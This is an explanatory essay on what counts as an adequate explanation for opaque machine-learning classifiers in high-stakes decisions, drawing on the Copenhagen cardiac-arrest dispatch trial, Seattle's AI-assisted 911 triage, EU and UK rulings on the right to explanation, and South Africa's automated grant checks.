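# What Counts as an Adequate Explanation for Opaque Classifiers in High-Stakes Decisions

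## What is an opaque classifier, and who asks it for explanations?

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, hospitals use them to sort scans into healthy and suspect, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims for investigation. Many of these models come from machine learning. Developers gather past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers well. Nobody writes down the rule the model follows, and with a large model nobody can state it afterwards either, so the people who must act on an output, or live with its consequences, ask for an explanation.

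### From a case to a score to a decision

The model receives a case as a list of numbers called features, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of each pixel in a scan. It combines these features into a score. The simplest models multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. A neural network repeats this operation many times, in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on, until the last layer produces the score. The system then assigns a category based on whether the score is above or below a threshold.

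Take an invented benefits office that investigates any claim scoring 50 or more. It computes the score like this:

score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB + 5C

A is 1 if the claimant recently changed address and 0 if not. B (a late income report) and C (a shared bank account) work the same way. The term 30AB adds 30 points only when A and B are both 1. One claimant has all three, so their score is 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 + 5 = 75, and the office opens an investigation. A real system would probably have many more features, but this formula is small so that anyone can check every explanation of it by hand.

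Nothing in the formula makes a score of 75 a 75% chance that the claim is wrong. Officials chose the threshold of 50, and a complete account of how the claim scored 75 would not explain why investigations start at 50 rather than 80. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong claims but also leads to investigations of more correct ones.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims in a year and 200 of them involve an overpayment. The classifier flags 160 of these (true positives) and misses 40 (false negatives). It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound claims (false positives) and does not flag the other 9,310 (true negatives). Three standard measures describe this performance.

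| Measure | Formula | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of bad claims that the classifier flags | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Specificity: the share of sound claims that it leaves alone | true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) | 9,310 ÷ 9,800 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value: the share of flagged claims that are bad | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | 160 ÷ 650 = about 25% |

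In the last row, three out of four claims the classifier flags are false positives, despite its respectable sensitivity and specificity, because bad claims are rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were bad, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 true positives and 400 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 80% with no change in the model.

The same arithmetic applies to emergency calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a cardiac arrest classifier that researchers in Copenhagen tested on recorded calls. It had higher sensitivity than the human dispatchers, but slightly lower specificity and a lower positive predictive value. Cardiac arrests make up a small part of all calls, so even a slight loss of specificity means many extra false alarms.

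These figures all describe groups, so they can't be used to tell whether the claimant with 75 points is one of the 160 or one of the 490. The demand for explanations begins roughly with that question about the individual.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this, which Hildt restates. A company or state may keep the model secret, the person looking at it may lack the specialist training to understand it, or the way machine learning works may make the model too complex to follow.

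These call for different remedies. If the benefits office hides its formula, a court can order it to publish. *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), by the philosopher Müller, calls such cases "shallow" because whoever runs the system could find the reasons and has decided not to share them. That decision may be defensible. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that detailed disclosure can help people attack a system and expose trade secrets. If the claimant cannot read a formula, an adviser who can read it is enough. But an order to publish a neural network produces an enormous file of weights, and according to CERRE, the raw values mean nothing to a reader even for very basic networks.

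Complex models are hard to understand partly because of their size, and partly because a network builds its own intermediate features during training, which need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) traces this second point to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called it "representational opacity". The training itself can also be opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not understanding the function a model has learned from not understanding how the model came to learn it, and argues that full access to the learning mechanism does not resolve the latter.

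Humphreys also supplied the definition of opacity that philosophers cite most often here, in a paper on computer simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know some "epistemically relevant" element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X could never know all of those elements because of the kind of creature X is.

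So opacity is a relation between a process and a person at a particular time. If the office publishes the benefits formula, it becomes transparent to the claimant, though the official who wrote it could follow it all along. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* adds that opacity comes in degrees, since one person may know more of a process than another, and that where opacity is essential, no effort can reduce it below a certain level. The opacity of large language models currently seems well above that minimum. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies Humphreys's notion to these models and observes that engineers can no more follow the steps behind an output in real time than users can.

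Under Humphreys's definition, what counts as "relevant" can differ between readers. He gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a particular step to see why the theorem holds and another finds it too trivial to mention. A claimant under investigation surely needs to know that a late income report counted, but the order in which the computer did the additions hardly matters. Müller prefers a later version of the definition, by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey every step of its *justification*. The change matters for decisions about people because, Müller argues, someone who asks why their credit card application failed wants reasons that could justify the refusal, and a list of causes may contain none. Theories of explanation differ on what would satisfy such a person.

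### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. An applicant who asks "Why was my loan denied?" is asking for a local explanation. CERRE compares global documentation to the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which lists the active ingredients, doses and side effects without mentioning any particular patient.

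A good local explanation can be a poor global one. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a loan applicant for whom income is a sufficient explanation, because other applicants with the same income would very likely get the same decision, whatever their age. Income may not be a sufficient explanation across all applicants, because the model's decisions may depend on income together with existing debt.

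Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can follow its computation. Short decision trees qualify, and so does the benefits formula, once someone is allowed to see it. For an opaque model, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation of the output after training, often by fitting a second, simpler model to the first model's behaviour. Local post hoc methods are the most prominent way of getting an explanation today, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025). Writers use all these terms loosely, and many treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

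A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because a separate method produces it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with a nonsensical one, which would at least have raised suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified.

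Usefulness, which Sun (2026) calls utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is a separate property: whether an explanation helps people achieve what they set out to do. Jacovi and Goldberg show how it differs from faithfulness with a thought experiment. A system highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlighted words, distrust the highlighted punctuation, and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

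### Who asks, and why

*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) lists four groups who want explanations, and CERRE identifies nearly the same four from European law. These groups ask different questions.

The decision-maker, the person who acts on the output, wants to know whether to follow it. In the benefits office, this is the caseworker who sees a 75 on the screen. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Time is usually short. CERRE gives the example of a bank officer who has to understand why a customer looks like a money-laundering risk before reporting that customer to the police. Hind and colleagues expect decision-makers to want explanations in the terms of their own profession and to have limited patience for complicated ones. Their needs can also change. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021)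 notes that a doctor who is new to a risk-assessment tool wants an overview of the system, and later wants the reasoning about a particular patient.

The decision subject, the person about whom the decision is made, asks whether it is wrong and what can be done about it. Recourse requires information that lets the person obtain a different decision in future, while contestability requires enough information to demand that the office revoke the decision it has already made. If the office logged the claimant's income report as late by mistake, the claimant needs to know that lateness counted in order to dispute it. Advice on filing earlier next year would not help with that. The person might also challenge the model itself as biased. Hind and colleagues think that decision subjects can cope with the least complexity and jargon of the four groups.

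Auditors and courts ask whether the system is lawful, mostly after the decision has been made, when they have more time. An auditor looking for discrimination has to examine many cases together. Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise suppose that a hospital or a drug regulator would rather see the patterns a model has learned across many patients than its reasons in one case. A judge hearing a single claimant's appeal also needs an explanation of that claimant's score of 75.

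Developers want to know what is broken. Samek and Müller recount how the winning entry in a well-known image-recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright watermark. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried one, and nobody noticed for years. Accuracy figures could not have revealed the fault, because the test pictures carried the watermark too. It was found using heatmaps that showed which parts of a picture drove the output. Pixel-by-pixel technical detail is an advantage for this purpose, but it would be useless to most benefit claimants.

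One document seems unlikely to serve all four. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the rigorous documentation regulators and auditors may demand can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations that use these methods, found that local explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists checking a model before release, and seldom to the people who used its output or were affected by it. Those interviews are old now, but CERRE similarly complained in 2023 that computer scientists had built the techniques for their own work, and that readers without a strong background in mathematics or computing could understand little of them.

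## What does an explanation have to do in an emergency?

When someone's heart stops, a bystander calls for help, and the dispatcher has to work out from the call what has happened. If it is a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher talks the caller through chest compressions while an ambulance is coming. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, and that dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise only about three-quarters of arrests. The city's emergency service tried to improve this by using the classifier from the recorded-call tests on live calls, where it alerts the dispatcher but gives no explanation.

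### The Copenhagen trial

Software transcribes each call live, and every second the classifier recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. The screen doesn't show the model's confidence or which words triggered the alert.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these alerts helped. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the classifier processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomly split 5,242 of the flagged calls into two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, and in the other 2,661 the system recorded the alert but hid it. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a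 vehicle with a physician.

The researchers then removed every call that the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry did not confirm as an arrest, along with some others, such as repeat calls and calls in which someone had already begun compressions. This left 654 arrests to compare.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
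| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). Yet of all 1,110 arrests in the processed calls, the model recognized 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%.

Dispatchers score higher in the table (above 90%) than overall (77.5%) because the table covers only arrests that the model had flagged, most of which were easy to recognize. Dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients, as Hildt notes, though the model missed fewer.

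The alerts had less room to help than the overall figures suggest. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests with the alerts hidden, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. That is less than the 10-point difference Blomberg and colleagues had used to plan the size of their trial. They observed a gain of 2.6 points, and a standard calculation from their counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to +6.8. This result is compatible both with a slight harm and with the alerts closing most of the gap, so it doesn't show that the alerts were useless. Dispatchers in the control group may also have learned from alerts they had seen on other calls, which would make the difference look smaller.

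Still, in 22 calls the dispatcher did not recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen. An explanation might have changed what happened in those calls.

### Why most alerts were false

Arrests are even rarer among these calls than bad claims were in the benefits office, so most alerts are false despite a specificity of 97.4%:

- calls without an arrest: 169,049 − 1,110 = 167,939
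- false alerts: 2.6% of 167,939 = about 4,366
- true alerts: 85% of 1,110 = about 944
- share of alerts that were true: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%

When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests across both groups. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts came from calls that got the full emergency response anyway, so most of those calls were not trivial. Whether a service would accept the extra dispatches might depend on whether it has ambulances to spare.

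### What could sort the true alerts from the false

A dispatcher who sees an alert needs a way to tell the 17.8% of alerts that are true from the rest. Before any alert, the odds of a cardiac arrest are about 1 to 151. An alert is about 33 times as likely in an arrest call as in any other call (85% against 2.6%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 4.6. To reach an even chance, the dispatcher needs a further sign that is about 4.6 times as common with true alerts as with false ones.

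Many faithful explanations would not provide that sign. For example, the screen might highlight the words "he won't wake up". These may be the words that drove the score, but if callers use them as often in false alerts as in true ones, the chance of a cardiac arrest is still 17.8%. The highlight is more useful when the trigger is plainly wrong, such as when the caller was describing how a relative died last year or the software misheard a word. The dispatcher heard the conversation and could dismiss such an alert at a glance.

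A probability might help more than highlighted words. If weak alerts are correct one time in twenty and strong alerts one time in two, showing the probability helps the dispatcher a lot in deciding what to do. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about half of the calls it gives a 50% probability are arrests.

Dispatchers have very little time to read an explanation. They recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert in the group with visible alerts, and 22 seconds after it in the group with hidden alerts. An explanation that takes 15 seconds to read uses up most of the model's 20-second lead while the caller is still talking.

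The dispatcher could also spend the time questioning the caller. Under the Copenhagen protocol, as Amann and colleagues describe it, dispatchers should respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is evidence about the patient, unlike highlighted words, which are evidence about the model. An on-screen explanation has to be more useful than asking that question, or at least help the dispatcher ask a better one.

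Explanations of alerts can't help with the arrests the model misses, about 166 of the 1,110, because the model raises no alert for them. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reports that a later study of the system's errors found that missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers. Dispatchers would have to learn about these weaknesses before the call comes in, through training and a global explanation of the model.

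### Two ways to develop the system

Amann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, discussed the system in four online workshops and described how it might develop with and without explanations.

Without explanations, the case for using the classifier depends entirely on its performance. Amann and colleagues would want strong evidence from randomised trials, and proof that the system works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities, because the dispatcher cannot spot a wrong prediction. If the developers can't get enough recordings of some group, the system should at least detect when it is processing the speech poorly, notify the dispatcher and make no prediction.

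A trial can show a benefit only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but they have little reason to act on them until a trial has shown a benefit. Amann and colleagues believe this happened in Copenhagen. They suggest a teaching module that explains the evidence so far, what the performance figures mean in practice and how to deal with an alert. The module would be open to criticism from dispatchers.

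With explanations, the screen would highlight the words or phrases that most influenced the alert. A general-purpose post hoc method such as LIME could produce the highlights. The dispatcher might then notice that a phrase they had dismissed early in the call mattered, or see that the alert was based on words they consider unimportant. But the model is proprietary, so more specialised methods might need the vendor's cooperation. The service would also have to validate the explanations separately, train dispatchers to read them and design them to be understood very quickly.

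Amann and colleagues go further and argue that a system like the one in Copenhagen does not really support decisions unless it comes with explanations. They use the German Data Ethics Committee's distinction between algorithm-based decisions, in which the system informs a human, and algorithm-driven decisions, in which it leaves the human very little room to decide. A dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only comply or refuse, so Amann and colleagues place the Copenhagen system closest to the algorithm-driven kind.

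This argument seems too strong. A smoke alarm also comes with no explanation, and people use it by going to look. The dispatcher can likewise question the caller, and knowing that roughly one alert in six is correct helps in deciding how hard to press. The argument would apply better to a system whose output the user cannot check independently.

The scenario with explanations also assumes that the explanations are accurate and useful, which would still need to be shown. Amann and colleagues themselves cite experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for people to recognise a model's wrong predictions. They oppose a general legal requirement for explainability and want each medical system assessed on its own.

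### Why did dispatchers not act on the alerts?

Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have played an essential role, but stresses that no empirical study has investigated the reasons. Several other causes would have produced the same result.

False alarms are the best documented of them. A dispatcher who had followed up a handful of alerts and found no arrest would have had good reason to give the next one less weight. Dispatchers saw an alert on only about one in 65 calls, so interruptions were probably less of a problem than how often the alerts were wrong. Highlighting words would not change the number of false alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce it, but the model would then miss more arrests.

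Poor preparation is another possible cause. Blomberg and colleagues write that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more education. Amann and colleagues' assessment named lack of trust as a possible cause, but distrust is hard to treat as a separate cause because false alarms, too little training and missing explanations would all produce it. Anyone who cites distrust still has to say why the dispatchers felt it and whether it was a mistake.

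"Ignored" may also be the wrong word for much of what happened. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, and nobody knows how many of the remaining 22 alerts they considered and rejected.

A trial could separate these causes by giving all dispatchers the same training and threshold but showing the triggering words to only half of them. A second comparison could vary the training and keep the screen the same. The review by Lee and colleagues, which covers research on AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026, found only two randomised trials. Both compared working with a model's help to working without it, so neither shows what an explanation adds.

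Leonardsen, Hardeland and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, interviewed 24 ambulance workers in Norway and Sweden and had them try an AI stroke detector on simulated patients. The detector is a helmet that takes a measurement in about 45 seconds. Most said they would give its result less weight than anything else they had. In obvious cases near a hospital, several would not spend the time on any additional tool. They saw more use for it with vague symptoms such as dizziness. All of them wanted it to distinguish a bleed from a clot, because the two need different treatment and, in some regions, different hospitals. They were asking for a more useful output, which no explanation of the existing output would provide.

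Trust mattered to these crews too, but it involved others besides the person using the device. Several complained that hospital doctors did not believe the crews' assessments, and thought everyone in the chain of care would have to know the tool. Most of the Swedish participants would still have driven to the hospital if the helmet reported no stroke but the patient appeared to be having one.

### Dispatch in 2026

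The evidence has not grown much since the Copenhagen trial. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies, 11 of which developed a model and tested it on past data. None of those 11 tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked the model's calibration, so a dispatcher would have no good reason to trust a displayed probability.

The other randomised trial, by Spangler and colleagues, studied how to decide which patient gets an ambulance first when there are too few. Correct prioritisation rose from 62.5% to 68.3% with help from a model. The result only just reached statistical significance (P = .047), and Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. They suggest that explanation methods may support dispatchers' trust, but also call for training against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically.

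According to Carey (2026), in *Survey*, 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals in the December 2026 survey thought AI should be used first for routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed that the city's fire department had been using software from Corti, the Danish company behind the cardiac arrest research, to analyse emergency medical calls without the callers' knowledge. Since December 2023, the software has prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers make the final decision, and the department says it does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt.

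A false prompt in Seattle can delay help for someone who needs it, whereas a false alert of cardiac arrest in Copenhagen sends help to someone who does not. The nurse line is exempt from Seattle's usual standards for ambulance arrival. In 2022, before the prompts began, a caller transferred to it waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead at home, and her estate is suing.

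Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, so the prompts probably influenced dispatchers, but the increase doesn't show that the prompts identified the right callers. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but he said they did not. The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

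Nobody had told Seattle's residents that the software existed, what it recommended or how often it was wrong. The department could have told them the first two at any time, without any method for explaining a neural network. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) recounts that a technology officer in the city government recommended in 2019 that the department plan to share details with the public. The officer's memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race. When the memo came to light in November 2026, experts called for the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026).

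The city has responded in part. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that council members questioned the programme in September, and that one of them, Rob Saka, insisted that humans stay involved throughout. Officials are also considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a different Corti product, which takes notes for ambulance crews. It requires crews to tell patients, where they can, before they start recording and to respect a refusal. Doing the same in the opening seconds of an emergency call would be harder, but a public notice would take none of the caller's time.

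### Disasters, and the time before and after

The time available for an explanation varies between stages of a disaster. After an earthquake, a classifier can grade buildings in satellite images by how badly damaged they look, so that rescuers know where to start. A person who graded a building as destroyed would probably explain the grade by pointing to the missing roof or the rubble around the walls. A saliency map would highlight the patch of pixels that drove the output, and the viewer would have to guess whether the classifier relied on the rubble or the shadow next to it. Hildt describes the same problem with medical heatmaps and warns that clinicians may assume the model relies on the features they themselves consider relevant.

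A coordinator deciding which street to search first can hardly study a heatmap for each building. A list that puts the most certain cases first and flags images obscured by cloud or smoke would likely be more useful. The heatmaps could be valuable months earlier, when developers are checking whether the model relies on shadows to grade buildings.

Wildfire forecasts leave more time from the start. Feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the score, might show planners that dry vegetation raised the forecast in one district and strong wind raised it in another. These numbers describe only what the model relied on. Clearing brush in the first district would prevent fires only if brush helps cause them there, and planners have weeks to check this with people who know the land. A crew chief facing a fire that afternoon needs the forecast, a sense of how far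 to rely on it, and a quick way to report that it looks wrong.

People who review an emergency afterward have the most time and ask the most detailed questions. An investigator looking into a delayed ambulance wants to know what the system displayed and when, what the dispatcher did, and whether similar callers had the same trouble. The law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". Explaining what happened requires records, and Lee and colleagues recommend that services document the AI's outputs, the dispatchers' overrides and the final decisions. Blomberg and colleagues could count the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert only because the Copenhagen system had stored the exact time of every alert, including the ones it hid.

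## What must public bodies and lenders explain to the person affected?

A person's legal right to an explanation depends mostly on where they live and how much of the decision a human made. The European Union has the most developed rules, and the leading case on them began with a €10-a-month phone contract.

### CK and the credit agency

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

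The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that an Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had disclosed enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK went back to court, and a Vienna court had to work out exactly what information the agency owed her.

That court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason to check, because the score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, which is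 hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation, since it mentions one only in its preamble, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) still describes the right as implicit. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The person can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The agency must provide this explanation even if its model is complex.

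Sending CK the algorithm would not have met this standard. According to the court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They based the standard on the explanation's purpose, because people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

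If the same standard applied to the invented benefits office, its letter to the claimant with 75 points might list the change of address, the late income report and the shared bank account. It might add that the score would have been 35, below the threshold of 50, if the report had been on time. This explanation is short, and the claimant can act on it if the office logged the date wrongly.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account of equal weighting would be inadequate if the agency had calculated the score another way, and the court held that the agency must explain any difference between the result it disclosed to CK and the one that led to the refusal. But a short explanation gives CK little information for checking whether it is true, and the expert's longer list would have helped her do that.

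The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the required information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. It also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that has the formula could compare it with the explanation if it has the staff to do so, though for a neural network this would take more than reading the file.

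### Who made the decision?

The GDPR right to an explanation depends on Article 22, which covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In an earlier case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank would have struggled to explain a score it had not calculated.

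The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The duty to explain then falls on the agency, which has the information. It remains unclear how strongly the third party must rely on the score. The rule covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it might not cover a loan officer who overrides a third of the scores.

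Two newer EU rights depend less on this question.

| Right | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18(8) | A lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
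| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Because it covers any assessment that *involves* automated processing, a lender can't avoid the directive by having an employee approve each refusal. The borrower can also state their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

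Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made by people. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess eligibility for public benefits, assess creditworthiness or classify emergency calls, so it would cover a dispatch classifier like Copenhagen's. The right is weaker than the GDPR's in one respect, because an office could describe the system's role ("the score put your claim on a list, and a caseworker reviewed it") and the main elements of the decision without explaining how the model calculated the score of 75. That may well be the more useful explanation for someone whose main objection is to what the caseworker did.

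However, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then.

### When an official signs

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. These safeguards let people receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. They do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if the model strongly influenced the result, as when a caseworker reads the file and then follows the score.

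*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq 2026) argues that officials in such cases have an older duty to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock formulated this duty in a 1970s case between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with the previous plan for comprehensive schools, but he had never established whether it could run a reasonable selection without the teachers.

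Huq would apply this to the model as well as to the facts of the case. The more an official relies on a recommendation, the more they should find out about whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. In the benefits office, an official who stopped payments because of a high score, without knowing that three out of four flagged claims are sound, would lack a fact more important than most of what is in the file. On this argument, the error figures may matter more to the official than an explanation of how the score was produced.

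The duty to inquire is modest in practice, because the courts let the authority decide how far to inquire and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough where a model contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is sufficient, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential once an official relies heavily on that system, but a court might not accept this argument.

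The Tameside duty also concerns what the official knows, not what the official tells the claimant. Other law fills some of this gap. The barristers' magazine Counsel points out that UK benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. But claimants have to know there is something to ask about, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It also describes the law as "patchy and confused".

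### A simple rule and a closed appeal

The largest recent case about automated public services concerns a system that anyone can understand. South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month (about $23) to adults with almost no income. Each month the social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. The system rejects any applicant whose account received more than R624 that month.

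In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court in Pretoria found the checks unconstitutional. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money the applicant was holding for somebody else. Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. People remained listed long after their circumstances had changed. The government argued that applicants should update their own entries, which Judge Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government.

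The agency could have told each rejected applicant, "You received R700, and the limit is R624." This local explanation would have been concise and completely faithful to the system, but nearly useless, because the rules did not let applicants submit new evidence on appeal, even proof that the R700 was a neighbour's money. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow, and Twala struck out the word "not" from the regulation that said applicants may not rely on new information. Twala also ordered the agency to accept applications in person and limited "income" to money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments.

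The number of eligible people the checks shut out is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 research report which estimated that 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people, were wrongly rejected because of outdated employment data. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but new regulations also cut the income limit and moved all applications online at that time, so the checks can't account for the whole drop.

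The government appealed. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, its lawyers told the hearing on 25 August 2026 that about 15 million people were on the system and that having humans process them would cause "administrative paralysis". They accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected.

The applicants' figures cast doubt on that. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants told the court the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and the agency rejects 99% of appeals. If a third of exclusions were wrong and appeals worked, far more than 1% of appeals should succeed, unless most people who appeal have weak cases. Appeals that repeat the same check on the same data would produce a rejection rate like 99%. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision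 on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by 25 November.

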